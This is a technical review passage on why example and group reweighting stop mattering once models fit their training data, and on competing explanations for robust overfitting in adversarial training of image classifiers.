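With unequal weights, both training predictions have the correct sign from the sixth step onward. At that point the prediction for the new input is still 0.30 or −0.30. The weights can therefore affect predictions for some time after training accuracy reaches 100%, as Byrd and Lipton saw in their networks.

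The limit does change if $q_2$ is zero. Training then never uses the second example and ends at $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, whereas a tiny positive weight has no lasting effect. Starting from $(1,-1,-1)$ instead of zero also changes the limit, to $(1, 0, -2)$, which fits the same two labels but predicts 1 for the new input.

The argument so far assumes that the training loss reaches zero. Zhai and colleagues prove that it does if the learning rate is small enough and each example's weight converges to a positive value. For fixed weights, their proof bounds the speed of training by a quantity proportional to the smallest weight, so training can be slow when the weights are very unequal.

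They also tested the result on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, using a linear model with 784 parameters. ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all ended at the same parameters, and the group weights in group DRO settled at positive values.

In his doctoral thesis, *Contextures*, Zhai (2025) writes that the results also hold for momentum SGD and Adam as long as the training loss reaches zero. This is easy to see for momentum, because a running average of past steps is still a combination of training inputs. The claim is more doubtful for Adam, because Adam rescales each parameter's step separately. In the example above, with $q_1$ larger than $q_2$, Adam's first step is approximately proportional to $(1, 1, -1)$, which no combination of $x_1$ and $x_2$ can produce.

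### Classification and the max-margin limit

Classifiers usually minimize cross-entropy instead of squared loss. For two classes with labels 1 and −1, cross-entropy becomes the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, where the example's margin $m = y\langle\theta, x\rangle$ is positive if the model classifies the example correctly. This loss approaches zero only as the margin goes to infinity, so $\theta$ keeps growing after the model has separated the classes. The predicted class depends only on the direction of $\theta$, so the direction it approaches determines the classifier's eventual predictions.

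Under ERM, this direction is the max-margin classifier:

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{MM}} = \underset{\|\theta\|_2 = 1}{\arg\max}\; \min_{i}\; y_i \langle\theta, x_i\rangle$$

Xu and colleagues showed that fixed importance weights do not change this limit. Zhai and colleagues extended the result to weights that vary during training, provided the weights converge to positive values.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) point out in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it in the dataset three times. Extra copies do not change the smallest margin, so fixed weights have no effect on the max-margin classifier.

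The shape of the loss gives a second explanation. When the margin $m$ is large, the logistic loss is close to $e^{-m}$. Multiplying it by a weight $w$ gives $w e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)}$, so the weight has the same effect as subtracting $\ln w$ from the margin. A weight of 100 subtracts about 4.6, which matters a great deal when margins are around 5 but very little when they are around 500.

But margins grow slowly. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the distance between the current direction and the max-margin classifier that shrinks only in proportion to $1/\log t$, where $t$ is the number of steps. The bound at step 1,000 is not halved until step 1,000,000. The weights enter the bound as a constant, which is smaller when they are concentrated on the examples closest to the decision boundary. They can therefore affect how quickly training approaches the max-margin classifier, even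 though they do not change that limit.

Slow convergence is consistent with Byrd and Lipton's observation that the effect of the weights takes a long time to fade. After Zhai and colleagues trained their model on six images with the logistic loss for 10 million epochs, the reweighted and ERM solutions still differed slightly in direction, by a distance of about 0.06. Training stopped there because the loss was so small that the computer rounded it to zero.

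All of this requires data that the model can separate. Xu and colleagues show that if some examples overlap, the weights permanently affect the part of the solution that handles those examples. For a similar reason, the theorem doesn't apply to *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), which examines loss weights when only the last layer of a network is retrained and there are fewer parameters than examples.

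### Wide networks

A neural network is not a linear function of its weights, but a very wide one behaves almost like one during training. With many units in each layer, each weight needs to move only slightly to fit the data. The network's output then stays close to

$$f_{\mathrm{lin}}(x) = f_{\theta^{(0)}}(x) + \langle\theta - \theta^{(0)},\, \nabla_\theta f_{\theta^{(0)}}(x)\rangle$$

where $\theta^{(0)}$ is the starting point. This is a linear model in which the gradient $\nabla_\theta f_{\theta^{(0)}}(x)$ takes the place of the input $x$. If the gradients at the training examples are linearly independent, the argument about the span applies again.

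Zhai and colleagues prove that, for squared loss, a reweighted network and an ERM network with the same starting weights make nearly the same prediction after training on every input of length at most one. The difference is at most of order $d^{-1/4}$, where $d$ is the layer width, so halving this bound requires a network 16 times wider.

The theorem does not carry over to logistic loss without a weight penalty, because the network's weights grow without limit and eventually move too far from their starting point for the linear approximation to hold. Xu and colleagues use a different approach for nonlinear networks whose output grows as a fixed power when all the weights are scaled up together, which rules out the bias terms that most networks have. As the weight penalty shrinks to zero, the weights of such a network grow to infinity under any bounded importance weights, and the loss comes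 to depend almost entirely on the examples with the smallest margins.

Neither result strictly applies to the CelebA network, a pretrained ResNet-50 trained with cross-entropy and a weak penalty. The theorems describe a mechanism consistent with the network's behavior, but they do not prove that this mechanism caused the collapse.

### How strong must a weight penalty be?

Penalizing large changes in the network's parameters can make group weights matter, but only if the penalty noticeably raises the training loss. Zhai and colleagues add $\frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta - \theta^{(0)}\|_2^2$ to the training loss, where $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. This stops the model from fitting the data exactly, so the solution that training converges to depends on the example weights. But for a wide network with squared loss, they prove that if the average training loss ends below $\epsilon$, the predictions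 differ from those of ERM without a penalty by at most order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$.

The square root comes from the squared loss. If the average loss is $\epsilon$, the typical error on a training example is of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. In a linear model, $\theta$ is still the starting point plus a linear combination of the inputs, so small training errors mean that $\theta$ is close to the only point of that form with no errors.

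The two-example model shows the size of the effect. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the prediction for the input $(1,0,0)$ was 0 in the limit without a penalty:

| Penalty strength $\mu$ | Average training loss | Prediction for $(1,0,0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000025 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.087 | 0.17 |

Zhai and colleagues found the same pattern with their six images. With $\mu = 0.1$, the training loss still fell to about zero and the three methods reached the same solution. With $\mu = 10$, the loss stayed above zero and the solutions differed. This agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that group DRO needs unusually strong penalties to keep its advantage.

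The guarantee for logistic loss is weaker. It ensures that a penalized wide network agrees with the max-margin solution only on inputs where that solution's output is larger than a threshold proportional to $1/\sqrt{-\log 2\epsilon}$. Reducing the training loss from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers this threshold by only about a third, whereas it reduces the bound for squared loss tenfold. A small penalty could therefore still change predictions near the decision boundary.

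### How well do the assumptions fit real training?

The argument depends mainly on the assumptions that the example weights converge to positive values, the model is linear or extremely wide, and training continues without early stopping.

Fixed positive weights always satisfy the assumption about weights. Whether group DRO's weights satisfy it depends on how fast the losses shrink, because the logarithm of the ratio of two groups' weights changes in proportion to the running sum of the differences between the groups' losses. If the losses shrink by a constant factor at each step, this sum converges and the ratio settles at a positive value. Logistic loss typically shrinks only about as fast as $1/t$, and the running sum of $1/t$ grows without limit, so the same reasoning doesn't guarantee that the ratio settles. In the six-image experiment, group DRO's weights settled under both losses.

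The assumption about width is harder to defend. In the regime that Zhai and colleagues analyze, a network's features barely change during training, whereas practical networks learn new ones. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that results from this regime may not transfer to ordinary networks, but they defend it as one of the few settings that allow mathematical analysis.

The limit also doesn't determine how the weights affect the network earlier in training. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 training images each and two with 10. Without reweighting, the network could tell the two large classes apart by step 40, large classes from small ones by step 150, and the two small classes from each other only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it improved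 on all four classes together and had learned these distinctions by step 70. These results are for the training images, so they show faster fitting but don't establish better generalization.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis explain the result with a simplified model that drops the input images and trains each example's features directly. If the large classes have $R$ times as many examples as the small ones, ERM takes about $\sqrt{R}$ times as long to learn the difference between two small classes as between two large ones (about 3.2 times for $R = 10$). Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size remove this delay, but the model reaches the same final solution with or without them.

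### Losses that keep the weights relevant

The theorem for classification depends on the exponential tail of the logistic loss, so a different loss can escape it. Wang and colleagues use a loss that falls like a power of the margin. Once the margin $m$ is above a chosen point $\beta$, the loss is

$$\ell(m) = \frac{1}{[m - (\beta - 1)]^{\alpha}}$$

For large margins this loss is close to $1/m^\alpha$, so multiplying it by a weight $w$ has the same effect as dividing the margin by $w^{1/\alpha}$. This matters just as much at a margin of 500 as at 5. With the logistic loss, a weight instead subtracts a fixed amount from the margin, which becomes negligible as margins grow.

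Wang and colleagues prove that a linear model trained this way approaches the direction that minimizes $\sum_i w_i / (y_i\langle\theta, x_i\rangle)^\alpha$. In the two-example model with $\alpha = 1$, giving $x_1$ five times the weight of $x_2$ leads to the direction $(1, 5, -4)$ instead of $(0, 1, -1)$. $x_1$ then has twice the margin of $x_2$.

They also analyzed a setting in which the training data contain $\tau$ times as many examples of one class as of the other, while the test data are balanced. The usual importance weight for the smaller class would be $\tau$, but with $\alpha = 1$ their proof requires a weight of about $\tau^3$ to keep the two classes' influence on the model about equal throughout training. With this weight, the test error goes to zero as the dataset and the number of features grow, provided the class centers are far enough apart relative to the noise. The max-margin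 classifier has an error of at least 1/8 in the same setting if the imbalance is severe.

Wang and colleagues also tested the power-law loss on neural networks trained past the point of 100% training accuracy, using cat and dog images from CIFAR-10 in a ratio of 10 to 1 and a 2% sample of CelebA whose smallest group had 33 images. Importance weights had little effect with cross-entropy but clearly helped with the power-law loss, which raised test accuracy by as much as 9% over weighted cross-entropy. These results are better evidence about the cause of the collapse than the theorems alone, because the networks still fit their training data and only the loss was different.

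Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, keep the exponential tail and change the margin inside it:

$$\ell(m) = \omega_y \log\big(1 + e^{\iota_y} e^{-\Delta_y m}\big)$$

The weight $\omega_y$, the additive term $\iota_y$ and the factor $\Delta_y$ can each vary by class, or by combination of class and group. For linear models, Kini and colleagues prove that $\Delta_y$ affects the limit but $\omega_y$ and $\iota_y$ do not. A smaller $\Delta_y$ gives that class a larger margin. In the two-example model, setting $\Delta_y$ to 0.5 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$ makes the margin of $x_1$ twice that of $x_2$, which again gives the direction $(1, 5, -4)$.

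At the start of training, this adjustment works against the class it is meant to help. When the model's output is still zero, a factor of 0.5 has exactly the same effect on the gradient as a weight of 0.5, so that class counts for less. Kini and colleagues offset this by adding the term $\iota_y$, which speeds up training but has no effect on the limit.

Wang and colleagues compared the power-law loss with the loss from Kini and colleagues. On the cat and dog images, a carefully tuned version of the Kini loss was about 2% more accurate, a difference within the margin of error. On CelebA, group DRO achieved 8% better worst-group accuracy with the power-law loss than with the Kini loss. Group DRO can therefore remain useful in a network that fits its training data, if the loss function preserves the effect of the weights.

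### Why the shared solution fails small groups

If the max-margin classifier worked well for every group, it would not matter that group DRO and ERM both end there. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, explain why it can fail small groups. They use a linear model with three kinds of input:

- **A core feature**, which equals the label plus random noise. In Waterbirds, this would be the appearance of the bird.
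- **A spurious feature**, which equals the spurious attribute plus much less noise. This would be the background.
- **A large number of noise features**, which carry no information about the label. These would be details peculiar to each photograph.

The spurious attribute matches the label in the majority groups and is the opposite of the label in the minority groups. The noise features make memorization possible because, when there are enough of them, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular. The model can then correct its prediction for one example by adding a multiple of that example's noise vector to its weights, with almost no effect on its other predictions.

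Memorization makes the weight vector longer, which matters in the max-margin limit because finding the max-margin classifier is equivalent to finding the shortest $\theta$ that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. If each noise vector has squared length $s$, raising one example's margin by $c$ adds $c^2/s$ to the squared length of $\theta$. The total increase depends on how many examples the model has to memorize and how far their margins fall short of 1.

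Suppose 50 of the 1,000 training examples are in the minority groups. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the spurious feature has no noise, the core feature's noise has variance 1, and the model puts a weight of 1 on whichever of the two features it uses.

A model that uses the spurious feature gives every majority example a margin of exactly 1 and each of the 50 minority examples a margin of −1. Each minority margin must therefore rise by 2, which incurs a penalty of $4/s$ per example, or $200/s$ in total.

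A model that uses the core feature treats all groups alike, but noise leaves about half of the 1,000 examples with margins below 1. The penalty averages $0.5/s$ over all examples, for a total of $500/s$. Using the spurious feature gives a lower total, $200/s$ with 50 minority examples, even though the model then misclassifies new minority examples. With 200 minority examples, the spurious feature's total would rise to $800/s$, and the core feature's would be lower. In this simplified comparison, the two totals are equal when minority examples make up 12.5% of the data. The two minority groups in Waterbirds make up 5% of its training set.

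Sagawa and colleagues prove the general version of this comparison. The squared length of $\theta$ needed to use the spurious feature grows with the number of minority examples, while the squared length needed to use the core feature grows with the size of the whole training set. Their proof also covers models that use both features, and shows that the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 under certain conditions. Without the noise features, the model can't memorize examples, and a reweighted model can reach a worst-group error below 1/4 with enough data.

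The 2/3 result assumes extreme conditions. At most one example in 2,001 can belong to a minority group, and at least 100 examples must, so the training set needs more than 200,000 examples. Simulations by Sagawa and colleagues suggest that the effect also occurs in milder conditions. They used 3,000 examples, 10% of them from minority groups, and a core feature much noisier than the spurious one. Models large enough to fit all the training data did well on the majority groups and badly on the minority groups. As the memorization account predicts, large models did no worse than small ones on the worst group when the groups were the same size or when the spurious feature carried no information. In the same study, larger models also had higher worst-group error on CelebA and Waterbirds.

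The account also explains why removing majority examples can work when reweighting does not. In the example with 1,000 images, suppose training keeps the 50 minority examples and only 50 of the 950 majority examples. The penalty for using the spurious feature is still $200/s$, but the penalty for using the core feature falls to $50/s$. Giving the majority examples less weight instead would leave both penalties unchanged, because the model would still have to fit all 950. When Sagawa and colleagues cut the CelebA training set to groups of equal size, keeping only 3.4% of the images, a large network reached a worst-group test error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%.

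## What makes adversarial training overfit?

Researchers have not agreed on what causes robust overfitting. Most explanations start from the observation that, late in training, the network learns to fit perturbed training images it used to get wrong, while new images become easier to attack. The explanations differ on what triggers this late fitting, which training images are responsible, and why fitting them makes the network less robust on other images.

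### Cuts in the learning rate

In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) treat adversarial training as a game between a trainer, which changes the weights to lower the loss, and an attacker, which changes the images to raise it. They argue that cutting the learning rate makes the trainer stronger than the attacker, and the network then starts to memorize.

To test this, they trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs, using ten-step PGD with a radius of 8/255. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, robust accuracy leveled off and stayed level until the end. With the usual learning-rate cuts at epochs 100 and 150, robust training accuracy climbed to 94.7% while robust test accuracy fell. When they moved the cut to a different epoch, the fall moved with it. They also divided the rate by factors from 1 (no cut) to 20, and larger cuts made robust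 overfitting worse.

According to Wang and colleagues, the network memorizes non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label of an unmodified image but that an attack can reverse. An attack makes the network mistake a dog for a cat by adding non-robust features of cats. To check that these features carry real information, the researchers collected perturbed training images that had fooled the network, labeled each with the class the network had mistaken it for, and continued training without further attacks. Although every label was wrong, the network then classified more than 55% of unmodified test images correctly, compared with about 10% when the labels were random.

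They then took perturbed training images that had fooled the network at epoch 60 and tested later checkpoints on them. Without a cut in the learning rate, the later checkpoints classified fewer than 25% of these images correctly. With a cut, they classified most of the images correctly, but this improvement did not extend to test images.

Memorization could do harm by teaching the network to associate features of one class with the label of another. Suppose the attack adds cat-like features to a training photo of a dog. Before the learning-rate cut, the network labels the altered photo "cat". After the cut, it learns to label the photo "dog", and so comes to associate some cat-like features with that label. A new photo of a cat already contains such features, so the attack only has to strengthen them to get the label "dog", whereas before the cut it had to add features of another class.

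If this explanation is right, a network that often mistook training dogs for cats before the learning rate cut should more often mistake test cats for dogs afterward. Wang and colleagues found this correlation across pairs of classes. It grew steadily after the cut and stayed close to zero without one. In a more direct test, they added non-robust features to the training images at epoch 100 and trained for ten more epochs. Robust test accuracy fell further when the added features were stronger, but the effect was much weaker when the learning rate stayed high.

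They also varied the radius from 0 to 20/255. Robust overfitting grew worse up to about 10/255 and then became milder. They argue that a weak attack adds few non-robust features, leaving little to memorize, while a very strong attack prevents the network from fitting the perturbed images even at a low learning rate. The milder overfitting at larger radii agrees with the smaller absolute falls that Wei and colleagues measured above 8/255.

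The weak point of this explanation is its reliance on a learning rate cut, because the SVHN experiments of Rice and colleagues showed that robust overfitting can begin before any cut. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, also observed it at a fixed learning rate. In their largest network, robust test error fell, rose, and then fell again after about 1,000 epochs, a pattern known as double descent. In a medium-sized network it fell and then rose, and in a small one it only fell. These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues if the threshold that Rice and colleagues proposed is the learning rate at which a given network can start to memorize.

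### Images that are too hard to learn robustly

Two papers from 2026 trace robust overfitting to particular training images. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* calls an image robustly unlearnable if networks misclassify it under attack even when they are at their most robust. To find such images, the experimenters trained 60 networks of the same design, with six training methods and ten random starts for each, and saved each network at its peak robust test accuracy. With ResNet-18, all 60 networks misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images under ten-step PGD. All 60 correctly classified another 21,899, which the paper calls learnable.

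The number of unlearnable images depends strongly on the attack:

| Attack radius | Unlearnable images (ResNet-18) | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38 | 0.1% |
| 4/255 | 642 | 1.3% |
| 6/255 | 2,518 | 5.0% |
| 8/255 | 5,217 | 10.4% |
| 10/255 | 7,865 | 15.7% |

The number of unlearnable images also depends on the network. At 8/255, MobileNet-V2, a compact network, had 8,979, and a large Wide ResNet had 1,559. Most of the images MobileNet-V2 couldn't learn therefore can't simply be corrupted or mislabeled, since the larger network can learn them.

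The experimenters then shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images and left the other labels correct. A ResNet-18 still reached nearly 100% robust training accuracy on the shuffled images, which it could only do by memorizing them. Its robust test accuracy rose and fell almost as it had with the correct labels. When they shuffled the labels of an equal number of learnable images instead, robust test accuracy was much lower.

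The random-label test shows that the correct labels of the unlearnable images teach the network nothing useful about resisting attacks. It does not show that these images cause robust overfitting, because test accuracy fell with either set of labels. Another experiment in the same paper addresses the cause more directly by replacing up to 20% of the images in a learnable training set with unlearnable ones. As the share of unlearnable images grew, robust test accuracy fell further and the gap between training and test accuracy widened.

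Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, removed hard images from the full training set. They ranked the CIFAR-10 images by how often a network misclassified them over the course of training, then left out the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest:

| Images removed | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 51.8% |
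| 10,000 easiest | 87.3% | 49.7% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.7% | 53.4% |

Removing a fifth of the training data thus made the network more robust, but the gain is small and depends on how many images are removed and how robustness is measured. When Lee and colleagues removed only the 5,000 hardest images, robust accuracy rose by 0.8 points under a strong adaptive attack but fell by 0.3 points under PGD. Removing more than the hardest 20% made robust accuracy decline again.

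In one experiment, they trained models on only 10,000 images, either the easiest or the hardest. With ordinary training, test accuracy was 78.5% after training on the easiest images and 77.6% after training on the hardest. With adversarial training, robust accuracy was 39.6% with the easiest images and 8.7% with the hardest, which is worse than guessing among ten classes. The hardest images evidently contain plenty of information about their classes, but little of it remains usable under attack.

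The timing also fits, because robust training accuracy on the hardest images began to rise at the learning-rate cut, just as robust test accuracy began to fall, while accuracy on the easiest images did not change. A network trained on the 5,000 hardest images reached up to 100% robust accuracy on them, while a network that had never seen them scored 0%. Part of that gap is expected because the images were selected for being difficult. Lee and colleagues also repeated the random-label test with their own hardest images. Robust test accuracy again hardly changed, but accuracy without an attack fell, so the correct labels had been useful for ordinary classification.

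### How memorizing some images could weaken others

Robust overfitting affects far more than a few outlier images. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, 10.2% of test images withstood an attack on a ResNet-18 at its best checkpoint but not at its last, and only 3.3% withstood it at the last but not at the best. Any explanation based on hard training images has to show how memorizing them weakens the network's predictions for other images.

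Lee and colleagues study this in a linear model with two classes, labeled 1 and −1. Each of $m$ normal training images has a robust feature, which equals $\eta$ times the label plus noise of variance 1. The attack can change any feature by at most $\epsilon$, which is less than $\eta$, so it cannot reverse this feature on average. Each of $n$ hard images has a memorization feature instead. In training, the memorization feature is as reliable as the robust one, but on new images it is weak enough for an attack to reverse. Adversarial training gives the robust and memorization features weights in the ratio $m$ to $n$.

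Consider a new normal image with label 1. Its memorization feature is zero, so without an attack the model is right whenever the robust feature $x_0$ is positive. An attacker can lower both features by $\epsilon$. The model is then right only if

$$m(x_0 - \epsilon) - n\epsilon > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad x_0 > \epsilon\,(1 + n/m)$$

If $\eta = 2$ and $\epsilon = 1$, accuracy without an attack is 97.7%, however many hard images there are. Robust accuracy is 84.1% with no hard images and 77.3% when they make up a fifth of the training set. The weight on the memorization feature lowers accuracy only when an attacker exploits it. Real networks also keep their ordinary accuracy while losing robustness.

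The published theorem reaches a similar conclusion with a less convincing argument. Lee and colleagues prove that robust accuracy falls as $n$ grows, on normal and hard images alike, but their formula for normal images lets the attack change only the robust feature. The fall then comes entirely from a constant in the model that favors one class. When the two classes are mirror images, the natural value of this constant is zero, and the formula then gives no fall. The model also assumes that hard images have no robust features, so it can't explain why such images exist.

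*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* contains a theorem about a two-layer neural network. Each image consists of several patches. One patch contains a robust feature, and the others contain random noise. Learnable images have a feature that the network can represent, and unlearnable images have one that it can't. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. The network learns the learnable feature early. The loss on learnable images shrinks, and they soon have little influence on the weights.
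2. The loss on the unlearnable images stays high, so they keep changing the weights. The network can lower this loss only by fitting their noise patches.
3. The memorized noise gives an attacker a direction in which to push new images. A perturbation along it can outweigh the robust feature.

Robust test error approaches zero if all training images are learnable, but if even a few are unlearnable, it is at least about one half, including on new images that have the learnable feature. In the theorem, the number of unlearnable images is at most on the order of the logarithm of the number of input dimensions.

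This result is easier to obtain because the theorem assumes that the attack can change only the patch with the robust feature during training, but every patch at test time. The network therefore never trains against attacks on the noise it is memorizing. Real PGD training attacks every pixel, which should make memorization harder. The theorem shows that a few unlearnable images can be enough to destroy robustness, but not how much they contribute in practice.

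Further evidence comes from distillation, in which a student network learns from a teacher network's predicted probabilities. Across five distillation methods, students' robust accuracy fell from its peak by an average of 7.2 points when the teacher was confident about the unlearnable images, but by only 0.5 points when the teacher was uncertain about them. The two teachers also differed in other ways, but the result is what one would expect if pressure to fit these images causes the fall.

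However, the number of unlearnable images does not determine how severe robust overfitting is. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a small residual network lost 6.3 points of robust accuracy after its peak and a Wide ResNet lost 8.1, although larger networks have far fewer unlearnable images. Severity must also depend on how easily the network can memorize what it can't learn. This would also explain why robust overfitting becomes milder at very large radii. There are probably even more unlearnable images at those radii, but the attack is so strong that the network can't fit them. Here, the explanation based on hard images has to be combined with the balance between trainer and attacker that Wang and colleagues describe.

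### Label noise from the attack

Dong and colleagues attribute the overfitting to the labels. Adversarial training keeps the original label even when the perturbation has made the picture more ambiguous. If people would call a perturbed picture a dog only 90% of the time, labeling every such picture "dog" has the same effect as mislabeling 10% of them. Mislabeled data are a well-known cause of overfitting in ordinary training.

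Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the share $p_e$ of wrong labels in a training set of $N$ perturbed images. With probability at least $1 - \rho$,

$$p_e \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L} \;-\; \frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{2}{\rho}}$$

Here $q$ is the average probability that an unmodified image's assigned label is the true one, $L$ limits how fast the true label probabilities change with the image, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are bounds on their curvature. The last term allows for chance and is 0.006 for 50,000 images at 95% confidence.

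For small radii, the lower bound on label noise grows with the radius and with the ambiguity of the original images. This fits the finding that weak attacks cause little or no robust overfitting. But if everyone agrees on the label of every unmodified image, $q$ is 1 and the bound is negative, so it does not guarantee any label noise. At larger radii, the squared term dominates and the bound declines. This decline does not explain the peak near 10/255, because a lower bound can fall while the actual amount of noise keeps rising.

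Dong and colleagues support the theory with an experiment in which the attack does not adapt to the network being trained. They used an adversarially trained network to perturb 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, then trained a new network on the perturbed images in the ordinary way. The new network overfit markedly when the perturbation radius was 16/255. It did not overfit when trained on the original images or on images with Gaussian noise, even at a noise level of 80/255.

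This is evidence against the idea that overfitting requires a shift in the balance of a game, because here the attacker never responds to the network. But unlike normal adversarial training, the experiment used a tenth of the data and twice the usual perturbation radius, and the network never had to resist a fresh attack during training. It therefore shows that perturbed images with their original labels can cause overfitting, but not that they cause it in a standard run.

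Two other results from Dong and colleagues have more than one possible explanation. Robust overfitting weakened when they trained only on images whose labels several networks predicted with high confidence. They interpret these images as having cleaner labels, but the images are also easier to classify. Replacing the fixed labels with adjusted probabilities from an earlier network reduced the fall on CIFAR-10 from 5.9 points to 0.3. These softer labels are more accurate for ambiguous images, but they also put less pressure on the network to fit hard ones.

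The random-label test separates the two explanations better. Shuffling the labels of the 5,217 unlearnable images made roughly 9% of all training labels wrong but barely changed the robust test curve. If overfitting depended on the overall share of wrong labels, it should have become worse. The label-noise explanation still fits this result if, under attack, the original labels of these images were already no more informative than random ones. But then the same hard images are the source of overfitting under both explanations.

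### Do small-loss images contradict this explanation?

*Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* appears to reach the opposite conclusion. In its experiments, removing large-loss training images at about epoch 100 did not stop a network from overfitting, but removing small-loss images from the beginning of training did. The network fits small-loss images well, so easy images would seem to be the cause.

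However, an image's loss changes during training. The experimenters separated images that already had a small loss before the learning-rate cut from those whose loss became small only afterward. The second group, which was relatively hard before the cut, caused most of the robust overfitting, as one would expect if the network were memorizing hard images.

The way the experiment removes images supports this interpretation. Training skips an image whenever its current loss is below the threshold, so a hard image remains in use while its loss is large and drops out once the network starts to fit it. This prevents the network from memorizing the image completely. An image can also count as having a small loss while the network still gives its correct label a low probability. In a later paper by some of the same researchers, the threshold for CIFAR-10 is 1.5, which corresponds to a probability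 of 22% for the correct label.

The comparison across radii also shows that small-loss images are not harmful in themselves. Under weak attacks, most training images have a small loss, yet robust overfitting does not occur. The training set contains many large-loss images only under strong attacks, and the network may later memorize them.

If hard images are responsible, it is unclear why removing large-loss images just before the fall didn't help, when removing hard images did help in Lee and colleagues' experiments. Perhaps too many moderately difficult images remained. In the search for unlearnable images, nearly 23,000 CIFAR-10 images were classified correctly by some of the 60 networks but not by others. The two groups of researchers also ranked images differently, one by the loss at a particular time and the other by errors over the course of training. It is plausible but unproven that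 the two papers describe different stages of the same process. Tracking individual images would show whether those with a late drop in loss are mostly the unlearnable ones.

In *On the Onset of Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the effect of the images from that of the perturbations. At epoch 100, they removed either the small-loss images or only their perturbations. Removing the images greatly reduced robust overfitting. When they removed only the perturbations, robust test accuracy still fell sharply, so they concluded that the overfitting comes from the images themselves.

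This result is some evidence against the label-noise explanation, because an unmodified image has no mismatch between its label and its content. But training on these images without perturbations does not teach the network to resist attacks, so robust accuracy could fall for a different reason than in normal adversarial training.

Yu and colleagues attribute the fall to a growing difference between training and test data. As the network fits the training images more closely, it relies increasingly on features that resist attacks on those images but not on new ones. When these features dominate further learning, robust test accuracy declines. At very large radii, the network can't fit the training data as closely, which would limit the decline. This explanation fits the results but comes close to restating that the robust generalization gap grows. It doesn't explain which features fail to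 carry over to new images, or why.

### Features shared between classes

Wei and colleagues suggest an explanation based on features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. To measure how much a network uses these cross-class features, they computed how strongly each last-layer feature contributes to each class's score on test images under attack, then compared these contributions between classes. Similar contributions for cars and trucks indicate that the network relies on the same features for both.

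During training on CIFAR-10, this similarity rose until the best checkpoint and then fell substantially. Heat maps of individual images changed correspondingly. For one car that only the best checkpoint classified correctly under attack, that checkpoint used most of the car, including the wheels, while the final one focused on the roof. Networks lost more cross-class features at larger radii, and a network trained by distillation with little robust overfitting kept most of them.

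Wei and colleagues attribute the change to the labels. When the label gives "car" a probability of 1, the loss penalizes any probability the network gives to "truck", but wheels raise the scores of both. Suppose wheels are the only evidence and raise both scores equally. Then the probability of "car" can't exceed one half, however strongly the network responds to wheels, so the loss can't fall below $\log 2$, about 0.69. To reduce it further, the network needs features that only cars have.

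The arithmetic explains why the network learns class-specific features, but not why it would stop using wheels. Wheels still help rule out the eight other classes, and raising the scores of cars and trucks equally never increases the loss. Some other factor, such as a penalty on large weights or the effect of the attack, must force a tradeoff between the two kinds of features. Wei and colleagues analyze the effect of the attack in a simplified model, where larger perturbations make the network more likely to drop cross-class features.

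The evidence is also mostly correlational. Cross-class features and robust accuracy rise and fall together, but memorization could cause both changes. A network that classifies hard training images by their peculiar details can rely less on features that classes share. The loss of cross-class features may therefore accompany robust overfitting without being a separate cause of it.

### Counterparts in group-robust training

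The explanation based on a game between trainer and attacker does not apply well to group DRO, because group DRO's adversary changes only the group weights and can't add misleading features for the network to memorize. Worst-group accuracy can also collapse without a cut in the learning rate, as it does on CelebA.

Label noise from perturbations has no counterpart in group DRO, which does not alter the images. Cross-class features might have a counterpart in features shared across groups, such as a bird's shape, which is common to both backgrounds in Waterbirds. A network could come to rely less on shape as it fits the last training examples. This is speculation, but the measure Wei and colleagues developed could test it by comparing groups within a class instead of classes.

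The closest parallel between robust overfitting and the collapse of worst-group accuracy is the memorization of hard examples. In adversarial training, the network's learned robust features do not work for some images, so it fits those images using details peculiar to each one, much as the linear model of Sagawa and colleagues fits minority examples. In both cases, the model can reach near-perfect accuracy on a subset of the training data without learning anything that helps it in the worst case.

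The linear model does poorly on new minority examples because it relies on the spurious feature, not because of the details it memorized. In adversarial training, however, an attacker can deliberately push a new image in a memorized direction, so memorization can also cause errors on images for which the network has learned a robust feature.

This difference affects which data to remove. Lee and colleagues improved robust accuracy by removing the hardest images, whereas on CelebA, removing majority examples helped. Removing the minority examples from Waterbirds would leave a training set in which the background predicts the label perfectly.

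## Does the adversarial objective also lose its effect at zero training loss?

With $\ell_\infty$ attacks of a fixed radius, the usual choice in practice, the adversarial objective changes the solution that training converges to, at least in linear models. Group weights, by contrast, change the path of training but not where it ends in linear and very wide models. For some attacks and losses, long training does erase the difference between the robust objective and ERM, and in those cases robust overfitting and worst-group collapse would have a common mathematical cause.

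### Linear classifiers

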